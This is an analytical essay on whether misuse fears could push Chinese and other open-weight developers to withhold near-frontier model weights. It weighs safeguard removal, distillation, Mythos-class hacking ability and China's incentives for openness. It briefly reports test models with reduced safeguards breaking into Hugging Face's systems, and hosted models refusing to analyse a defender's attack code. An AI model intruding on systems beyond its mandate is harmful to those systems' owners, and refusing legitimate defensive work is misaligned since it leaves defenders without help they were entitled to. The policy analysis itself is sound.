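# Could the risk of misuse lead China and other open-source-leaning states to withhold near-frontier AI models?

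## Open-weight models, fast followers and why a release cannot be undone

The leading American developers of artificial intelligence (AI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. The leading Chinese developers mostly publish theirs for anyone to download for free. The Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, but they are now capable enough that governments and security researchers worry about their use by hackers or people who want biological weapons. Could that worry lead Chinese developers, and states that also favor open release, to stop publishing their strongest models? Much of the answer depends on politics and commerce, but it starts with the control a developer gives up by publishing a model.

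### Weights and hosted access

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model works. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often loosely call such models open source, but most releases leave out the training data and pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

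The alternative is hosted access. The model stays on the developer's machines, and users reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some arrangements fall in between, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights.

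Most of a developer's controls work only while the developer hosts the model. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch their requests for signs of abuse, close accounts, and run filters that block dangerous questions and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why these controls don't carry over to a model whose weights have been released. The checks and bans work because every request passes through the developer's servers, and a user with a private copy never contacts those servers. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but the user can leave it off.

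Refusals trained into a model are released with its weights, but they last only as long as the holder wants them to. Casper and colleagues conclude that any model's safeguards can be undone with enough effort, so developers can at most hope to make removing them difficult. Many people have already removed them. A search for versions stripped of their refusals on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

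Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded in June 2026 that probably no provider can fully prevent users from tricking a hosted model past its safeguards. But hosting gives developers a chance to notice misuse. CBS News reported that when Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai would not know about the same conversation on a downloaded copy of its model. Reports of misuse will therefore disproportionately involve closed models, whose developers can see it happening, so a lack of reports about open ones is not very reassuring.

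### No recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have deleted its own download page and published a better model, but it could not have stopped existing copies from running or spreading.

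A starker case came on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company that day to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply at once only by disabling both for every customer, so it did, though it thought the order was a misunderstanding. It had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The order could be enforced because Anthropic still controlled access to the models. If Beijing forbade Moonshot, another Chinese developer, to host its own open-weight model, copies on servers in Frankfurt or São Paulo would keep working.

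Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional". A developer that withholds a model can still publish it after a delay of some months, but it cannot take back a model it has published. They conclude that pre-release tests should trigger caution at a lower level of danger for an open release than for a hosted one.

A large model's size offers some protection against misuse, because few hackers own the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up calls for 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But this protection is limited, because other companies can host a published model, rent it out and choose which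 safeguards to keep. Smaller models also catch up. By an August 2025 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on a consumer graphics card match the most capable models in existence within a year.

### Why following is cheaper than leading

A fast follower is a developer or state that reaches a capability some months after the leader has shown it. The leader pays for the exploration, including the ideas that fail, and the follower starts out knowing that the capability is possible and often roughly how to achieve it. OpenAI announced o1, its first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering), in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1, four months later.

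Followers can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". American companies say that Chinese rivals distil their models on a large scale without permission. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), written for the Indian think tank Takshashila, reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of this and that the White House's science and technology director has accused Moonshot. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, judged that distillation was clearly part of how Moonshot had caught up but clearly nowhere near all of it, since Kimi K3 was also much bigger than its predecessors.

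Chinese developers also save money in two ways that don't involve copying Americans. First, many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only a fraction of the weights for each query. Moonshot's latest model activates about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. Second, Chinese developers publish their work, so each can build on what the others have released, while closed American companies each pay to solve the same problems in private.

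The size of the discount is hard to estimate. Kotasthane and colleagues quote Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, who said that Chinese firms spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones, for models 90 to 95 per cent as capable. Lee is not a neutral source. The famous low figures are also a little misleading. DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1 covers only the last stage of training, on top of a base model the company already had, and Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. That is a lot to spend on a model that will be given away, but open developers still have far smaller budgets than their closed rivals, as Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* observes.

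A follower can also see whether and how people misused the leader's model, and how the leader responded, before deciding whether to publish its own.

### The Chinese developers and their releases

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, made Chinese open-weight models famous when it released R1 in January 2025. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss of value of any company in American stock market history (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek in releasing open-weight models, including the search company Baidu, which had previously kept its models closed.

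Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, was already publishing its Qwen models before R1 came out. It released the Qwen3 series in nearly every size, starting in April 2025, and Qwen became the most downloaded family of open models in the world. But Alibaba did not publish the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

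Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University and is still known to many people as Zhipu, makes the GLM series. The other two developers are much larger. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has published open weights. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, with Tencent among the giants now releasing new AI products.

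Releases came faster after R1. Moonshot published Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), in July 2025, and a reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November. In April 2026 it released Kimi K2.6, within days of DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek itself estimated in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), rated V4 only narrowly ahead of Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. By then, one company withholding its model would not have changed much, because others had released models nearly as good.

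Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 1.6 trillion in the largest earlier Chinese models, and scored close to the best American models on popular tests. Moonshot first offered it as a hosted service and set 27 July as the release date for the weights, which it then published with a technical report and some of its internal tools, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). It released the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in much the same way, offering hosted access from 23 October and publishing the weights on 4 November. This time it had removed hacking-related material from the training data, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

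For the week or two between the two dates, Moonshot's finished model was in public use, but the company could still have decided not to release the weights.

### A leader holds back: Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human steering.

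Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. According to a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks.

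Repair was far slower. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A head start helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for maintainers to patch the flaws.

Anthropic loosened the restriction in steps. In early June it gave about 150 more organisations access. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 routes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By October security professionals could apply for one of three tiers of access.

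Anthropic could vet its partners, reroute requests and widen access gradually only because it hosted the model and kept control of the weights. A follower that matched Mythos and published the weights would give everyone its hacking ability at once, with no way to reroute requests. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast on 2 June that within 6 to 12 months many other companies would have models of this class and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That window opened in December 2026. Anthropic competes with the open-weight developers and has an interest in making them look dangerous, but the timing it forecast is consistent with the six-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability that Epoch AI measured in October.

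### Who would withhold what, and why

Either a company or a state could decide to withhold a model. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each choose what to publish, but the Chinese government could overrule them. Other governments could face the same choice over their own developers, as France could with Mistral.

Withholding can also take different forms. Anthropic never publishes its weights, and with Mythos Preview it restricted access to the hosted service too. A Chinese developer could withhold much less. It could keep selling hosted access to its best model but not publish the weights, publish them late, or publish a version that lacks the dangerous skill.

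The motive is the hardest part to establish, because outsiders can see only that the weights are missing. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, before Mythos existed, and a company that sells cloud computing has sufficient commercial reasons to do that. Kotasthane and colleagues expect Chinese restrictions to begin around late 2028, and they name consolidation at home, foreign users' dependence on Chinese technology and a market saturated with cheap models as the triggers, but not misuse. The narrow question is therefore whether fear of misuse, rather than money or rivalry, would lead a Chinese developer or its government to withhold the weights of a near-frontier model that it would otherwise have published.

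## The case that misuse will lead releasing states to hold back

A dangerous release could harm China more than it helps, which would be reason enough to hold back even if Chinese officials don't care about hacking victims abroad. The argument for this has four premises, some stronger than others.

### The premises

The argument starts with the claim that publishing a near-frontier model's weights gives dangerous abilities to anyone who wants them. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November 2026 that people would be able to do harm with models' hacking ability, and soon with their biological ability. Yao's employer publishes weights, so he has less reason to exaggerate the danger than a closed developer such as Anthropic. In a July statement, Anthropic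 said attackers may have the advantage in fields such as biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing a defense would take years even if everything went well.

Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Anthropic found so many flaws using Mythos partly because it had a skilled security team and enormous computing resources. A criminal who downloads a model's weights gets neither, so not just anyone could do the same. But a professional team can pass on some of its skill, since ordinary users can download a version that the team has already altered, as Tse and colleagues note.

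The next premise is that some of the harm comes back to the releasing state. Criminals could use a Chinese model against Chinese companies and ministries. Even if all the victims are abroad, China could get the blame, which Webster compares to the recriminations it faced over Covid. Lily Ottinger, a staff writer at ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, predicted in *Kimi and Xi* that the public relations crisis would come when a cyberattack shut down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a third country. The premise requires only that China suffer enough of the harm to matter, even if most of it falls on others.

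The state must also be able to stop the release. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, has no doubt that Beijing can do this, by legal or other means. It has slowed releases before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace recalled on ChinaTalk's podcast *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke read the government's October 2026 proposal for export controls as a reminder of this power rather than a decision to use it.

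It is less clear that officials would know in time which model to stop. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk saw no system in the Chinese government for catching an unusually dangerous model before its release. His colleague Irene Zhang doubted that regulators who talk to the companies all the time could be so ignorant. Which of them is right affects how much anyone can learn from past releases. Webster infers that Beijing did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since it could have blocked them and didn't. He had reasoned the same way in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, in his newsletter Transpacifica. But the inference works only if somebody in Beijing weighed the risk. If nobody tested these models for hacking ability, their release is weak evidence of how much danger officials would accept.

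Finally, the argument requires that a state can keep most of the benefits of openness while withholding only its strongest models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* expects China to keep publishing a wide variety of AI work but become less willing to share the weights of a model of unprecedented power. It quotes Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie, who called open and closed models the "two legs" of the industry in the *People's Daily*. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think Beijing is already moving towards such a scheme. Western proposals look similar. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, recommends sharing capable models under the right conditions and restricting them when there are credible threats of misuse.

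This is probably the weakest premise. A university that fine-tunes a small Qwen model would lose nothing if Alibaba kept its largest one closed, but the strongest models attract most of the attention, which brings in investors and staff. Chinese start-ups are also short of chips. Webster notes that they struggle to serve their users while training the next model, whereas a published model runs on other people's hardware. So offering only hosted access would be harder for Moonshot than it is for Anthropic.

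### When withholding pays

Together the premises give a condition. A state that considers only its own interests should withhold a model's weights when

p × H × s × m > B

The terms are:

- p is the chance that someone commits serious misuse with the released model while the model still matters.
- H is the worldwide harm if that happens, in money or some other common unit.
- s is the share of the harm that the releasing state bears, as damage at home or as blame.
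- m is the part of the harm that substitutes would not have caused anyway. It is 1 if the attackers had no other way to get the ability and 0 if another model would have served them just as well.
- B is the benefit that the state loses by offering hosted access only.

Multiplying p by H gives the expected harm. Multiplying that by m gives the marginal harm, which is the part the release itself adds, and multiplying again by s gives the portion the releasing state has to care about.

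Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of enabling a disaster that costs the world $300 billion. The releasing state would bear 20 per cent of the cost, and half of the harm would not have happened without the release. Releasing the weights therefore has an expected cost to the state of $3 billion. If the state would lose $2 billion in benefits by offering only hosted access, it should withhold the weights. These numbers are invented, as are those in the variations below, each of which changes one number from this starting case.

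| Situation | p | H | s | m | Expected cost to the state | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | $300bn | 20% | 50% | $3bn | $2bn | Withhold |
| A rival publishes a comparable model | 10% | $300bn | 20% | 20% | $1.2bn | $2bn | Publish |
| More of the victims are abroad | 10% | $300bn | 10% | 50% | $1.5bn | $2bn | Publish |
| The developer first makes the model less useful to attackers | 5% | $300bn | 20% | 50% | $1.5bn | $2bn | Publish |
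| Openness turns out to be worth more | 10% | $300bn | 20% | 50% | $3bn | $4bn | Publish |

Each change is enough to reverse the result. The change in m is the most awkward for a government because a foreign company can cause it overnight. Withholding the model then achieves much less, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

When most of the victims are abroad, the state publishes to keep a benefit of $2 billion even though the release adds $15 billion of expected harm worldwide. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a similar gap more formally, with a developer that weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears itself. Such a developer may publish too much if openness brings it users or makes its model the standard while other people bear the harm from misuse. The release in the $2 billion example could still be good for the world, since users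 elsewhere also gain from it and B doesn't include their gains.

Commey's model also helps with m, because it distinguishes attackers by how quickly they could find a substitute. If an attacker finds one at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the fraction of the ability that an open release adds for that attacker. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95, an average wait of just over a year, so after one year the release adds about 39 per cent of the ability. For opportunists who would never look for a substitute, λ is close to zero and the release adds nearly all of it. So m is low for a foreign intelligence service and high for a petty criminal, who is also least able to run a model that needs 64 chips. The case for withholding the largest models therefore depends a lot on attackers in between, such as a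 criminal group with money but without its own AI researchers.

Developers already make judgements about m. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI concluded before publishing gpt-oss that the model was not substantially more dangerous than what was already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Judging each release this way can understate the risk, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk that look acceptable one at a time can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases is 10 per cent more dangerous than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the model that preceded the first.

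If hackers black out a city with a Chinese model, people may blame China even if an American model would have worked equally well. For damage to reputation, then, m stays close to 1 whatever rivals publish. A government that worries mainly about its reputation therefore has a reason to hold back even when doing so prevents little harm.

The inequality also leaves out the option of publishing later. A state unsure about p would give up much less than B by waiting. Commey accounts for this by adding a separate penalty to open releases because they are irreversible. The penalty pushes an uncertain government towards delay, which is a milder restraint than never publishing.

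### Closer to the frontier

*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. It starts from a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for monitoring and early-warning systems. The Wire China, which first published the commentary, introduced it by saying that limits "may now be necessary".

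The inequality shows why this might be so. A stronger model raises p and H because it can do more for an attacker. It also tends to raise m. When a Chinese model trails the frontier by two years, attackers can probably find several comparable open models, but when it trails by four months, the only comparable models may be American ones behind account checks and filters, which are poor substitutes for a private copy. But B rises too, because a model that nearly matches Anthropic's best wins far more users than a mediocre one. The CNAS argument therefore holds only if danger grows faster than usefulness. That seems plausible for hacking, since a model that can complete an entire attack could be much more dangerous than one that can complete most of it, but it is not guaranteed.

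CNAS adds that nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities, so some judgements about which models are safe to publish will be wrong. Publishing a dangerous model by mistake would let it spread around the world, which is worse than delaying the release of a harmless one by some months. A cautious government would therefore set its threshold for withholding models well below the level it thinks is dangerous, and would withhold some harmless models as a result.

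The result also depends on which officials in Beijing weigh the benefits against the harms. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios from July 2026, Jordan Schneider argued that the Chinese government's benefits from openness are diffuse, such as good publicity and trouble for Western AI companies, while the harms fall on a security apparatus that doesn't want everyone to be able to hack. Officials facing a specific loss usually fight harder than those who might gain a little prestige. Schneider gave a combined probability of 80 per cent to two scenarios in which the full weights of China's first Mythos-level model stay private, at least at first. Zakaria gave the same two scenarios 55 per cent.

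In the more extreme of these scenarios, however, the state keeps the model as a weapon and uses it to hack other countries. Fear of misuse is then only part of the motive. A government that wants to be the only one with a capability would withhold the weights even if it expected no criminal to misuse them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

### What a follower learns from the leader

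Several Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI produces some extraordinary danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first. Webster says a fast follower can see what is coming and "swerve". Officials may therefore believe that China's lag behind the United States gives them time to block an open release that would bring the same danger to China.

The time available for officials to act may be shrinking. According to figures that Commey cites, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Within that lag, the danger has to become visible, and officials have to take it seriously and act. The Chinese approvals of 2023 took about as long. But Beijing could stop a single model without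 a complete set of rules, since a regulator could step in during the week or two between Moonshot's hosted launch and its release of the weights.

A more serious problem is that the leader's experience is a poor guide to misuse. American companies run their strongest models behind controls, so a follower learns what such a model can do but not what criminals would do with an uncontrolled copy. The world learned about Mythos's hacking ability from Anthropic's tests, not from a disaster. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Chinese officials feared Mythos could be used as a weapon against China. That fear is a good reason to want a Chinese equivalent, but it doesn't settle whether to publish one.

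Webster also acknowledges that officials who have watched the Americans deal with a new danger may feel confident enough to let releases continue, provided that developers make targeted fixes. If the worry is biological weapons, developers could leave key information out of the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Moonshot's November release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its filtered training data, fits this pattern better than it fits an abrupt turn away from open release.

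Webster therefore expects officials to restrict open releases only when the risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the benefits. This test is stricter than the inequality, which compares withholding a model with publishing it unchanged, because withholding must also be better than publishing a repaired version. In the invented example, a fix that halves p cuts the expected cost to $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion lost by offering only hosted access. Early warning leads to restraint if the available fixes are poor or ruin the model, but to more releases if the fixes are good or officials think they are.

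### After the first small disaster

Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that governments may do nothing until something goes wrong. In his view, the public hates to pay to prepare for a disaster and then overreacts once one has happened. If criminals use open models for hacking, he expects them to do billions of dollars of damage, after which everyone will panic and ban open weights. He doesn't think hackers could plausibly make the internet unusable, because governments would step in long before that.

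Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will kill two. He thinks those two deaths would be enough to make the government ban everything.

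He also gives the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attack while AI is only a little dangerous. In another example with invented numbers, going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase takes about nine doublings, or three years if each takes four months. If someone attempts a biological attack once every five years on average, the chance of no attempt in those three years is about 55 per cent, so the first attack would more likely than not come after AI had made it catastrophic.

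Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If attempts averaged one a year, the chance of three quiet years would fall to about 5 per cent. He also thinks that hacking alone would be enough to get people's attention. The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on guesses about terrorists, but hacking is so common that an AI-assisted attack may not stand out. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A campaign like that seems unlikely to affect politicians the way a single spectacular attack would.

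A warning could also come without an attack. Webster suggests that a laboratory demonstration of a dangerous pathogen made with AI's help could be enough to persuade Chinese leaders to act. Researchers can choose when to attempt such a demonstration, so it could come early even if a terrorist attack doesn't.

Alexander's prediction was about governments in general, and it needs some adjustment for China, because an attack on American hospitals might cause panic in Washington without harming China much. Vinh Nguyen, senior fellow for AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that criminals with open models would harm both Chinese and American citizens. But he told Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, that the two governments won't agree on open weights until a major incident forces them to.

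The incident that prompted that interview shows that a scare can also help the case for openness. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but they refused to process the attack code. The team completed the analysis with its own copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, as Commey describes. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The incident is a weak test of Alexander's prediction, because no criminal was involved and an open model helped the victim. But a government could reasonably have concluded from it that defenders need models they can run themselves.

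An incident caused by an open model would be different, and in the invented example it wouldn't have to change officials' minds much. Officials who put p at 5 per cent would publish, but they would withhold if a scare raised their estimate to 10 per cent. But the model that caused the scare would already be public. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, a fictional Z.ai model called GLM 6, which has Mythos-level hacking ability, spreads around the world, and Beijing responds by tightening licensing for every later model. Attackers would still have GLM 6, so withholding another model of the same strength would prevent little. Withholding makes sense only for models clearly stronger than the one that caused the incident.

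## The case that China will keep releasing its best models

People who expect China to keep releasing its strongest models mostly accept that the models carry risks. They think that B, the benefit the state would lose by offering only hosted access, outweighs the harm it would suffer from releasing them. According to The Strategist, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that open source has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to drop it. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) calls open-source models China's biggest selling point on the global stage.

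Cheung and Wang add that Beijing counts sovereignty and economic development as parts of national security. On this view, withholding a model harms China's security as well as its commercial interests, because it leaves the country poorer and more dependent on others.

### Making up for scarce chips

American export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in 2026 that China has 5 per cent of America's computing power, which he thought put it two years behind. On tests, Chinese models trail American ones by months, so their developers evidently get a lot out of the chips they have.

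They also have much less money to spend. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google put at least $350 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers put in less than $40 billion. The paper also cites an estimate of $98 billion for China, so the ratio could be nearer four to one than nine to one. The gap between individual models was wider, with xAI's Grok 4 taking about 33 times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

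Publishing the weights eases the shortage of chips, because other companies can then serve many of the users on their own chips. The developer loses revenue from those users, but not necessarily all of it. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Webster reports that Alibaba has also sought a share of outside hosts' revenue from its Qwen 3.8 models.

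Outsiders also improve the models they download. Luong found that by March 2026, developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen to Hugging Face, more than were derived from any Western model family. Some of this work comes from Alibaba's Chinese rivals. ByteDance adapted a Qwen model to make a small video-captioning model, which was the most downloaded model on the site in late 2025. Alibaba had already paid for the expensive part of the training, so ByteDance could concentrate on captioning.

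Published weights also help the makers of Chinese chips. Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips, and a rival chip is of little use until popular models run well on it. When the weights are published, Huawei's engineers can adapt the models to its chips themselves. DeepSeek said it had designed the data format of an August 2025 model for the next generation of domestic chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its V4 model running on the day of its release, according to Sharma. Liang told his investors that Nvidia's software advantage was crumbling fast, but also that it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

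### Users who want their own copy

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said that openness had made DeepSeek famous and that a Chinese company had little choice but to release its models openly if it wanted American customers, because "people just don't accept your API". Those customers may worry that the company or the Chinese government will read their data. If they run Z.ai's GLM models on their own machines, they send no data to China.

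American policy has since given foreigners a similar reason to distrust American companies. When Washington made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that the order could greatly help downloadable models, including Chinese ones. Z.ai released a large open model the day after the cut-off.

Chinese institutions have the same concern. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese legal scholars argue that a bank that relies on a foreign-hosted model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model and could lose the service at any time. A model hosted in China would keep the data in the country and allow inspection, but the bank could still lose the service. If they have the weights, government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline and train it further on classified data.

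Published weights are also hard for the US government to block. A rule it issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. By September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading Chinese models would be lawful.

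The adoption figures suggest that the strategy has worked. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face in August 2025, and seven of the ten most downloaded models that November and December were Chinese, according to Luong. Downloads are a crude measure, though, because a hobbyist's experiment counts the same as a bank's installation. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service. Lower prices also help. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the fragments of words by which developers charge), compared with $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on a combined index of tests.

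### Models as foreign aid

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Its declared purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. The UN secretary-general attended, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy signed.

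Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up about a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. The bank's financing takes a long time to arrange, whereas WAICO, in their view, mainly offers access to models that anyone can already download. Xi also promised 5,000 training places over five years, joint centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Sheehan suspects that China will follow through less than it did on the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, because the government has less money. If so, open models are all the more useful as aid, because Chinese companies have already paid to train them.

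Beijing also hopes for influence in return. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. Sharma thinks China is repeating Huawei's success in telecommunications, where cheap state credit put Chinese equipment into networks and replacing it later proved very expensive. This time the models are free, and China sells the cloud services and chips that go with them. Huawei has opened data centres in Egypt and launched an Arabic model alongside them.

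Rich countries have also built on Chinese weights. Rakuten made what was then Japan's largest model from DeepSeek V3, partly with government money. Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen.

None of this amounts to much dependence yet. Sharma notes that a ministry that can switch to an American model next quarter is still only a customer, and that Southeast Asian projects have deliberately mixed American and Chinese models. In 2025, Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees a once-in-a-generation chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology while there are no cheap, open American alternatives. But she notes that China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology have not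 been very successful. She wants to see a broader range of countries join WAICO before she believes in it.

Beijing would embarrass itself if it stopped exporting its best models soon after founding WAICO. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* says that the restrictions officials were discussing that summer could undermine the claim that China, unlike America, shares its AI with poorer countries.

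### What Xi said

Xi Jinping attended Shanghai's World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In the only sentence on open source in his speech, he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official English translation). Many commentators took this to mean that China had decided to keep releasing model weights.

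"Open source and openness" is a four-character Chinese slogan that first appeared in 2017 with China's national AI plan, before large language models existed. State media used it for data sets and cloud computing, and as recently as March 2026 for the design of AI chips, according to The Strategist. The slogan is vague enough that Beijing could stop publishing its strongest models and still claim to follow it. Webster agrees about the history but thinks the phrase now refers to open weights, among other things.

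Alibaba may have understood it that way too. It had kept its latest model, Qwen 3.7, closed, but two days after the speech it said it would open the next one. According to The Strategist, the speech was the likely reason. Officials and companies gain from linking their plans to Xi's words, as Sheehan explains, so even a vague sentence can change what they do.

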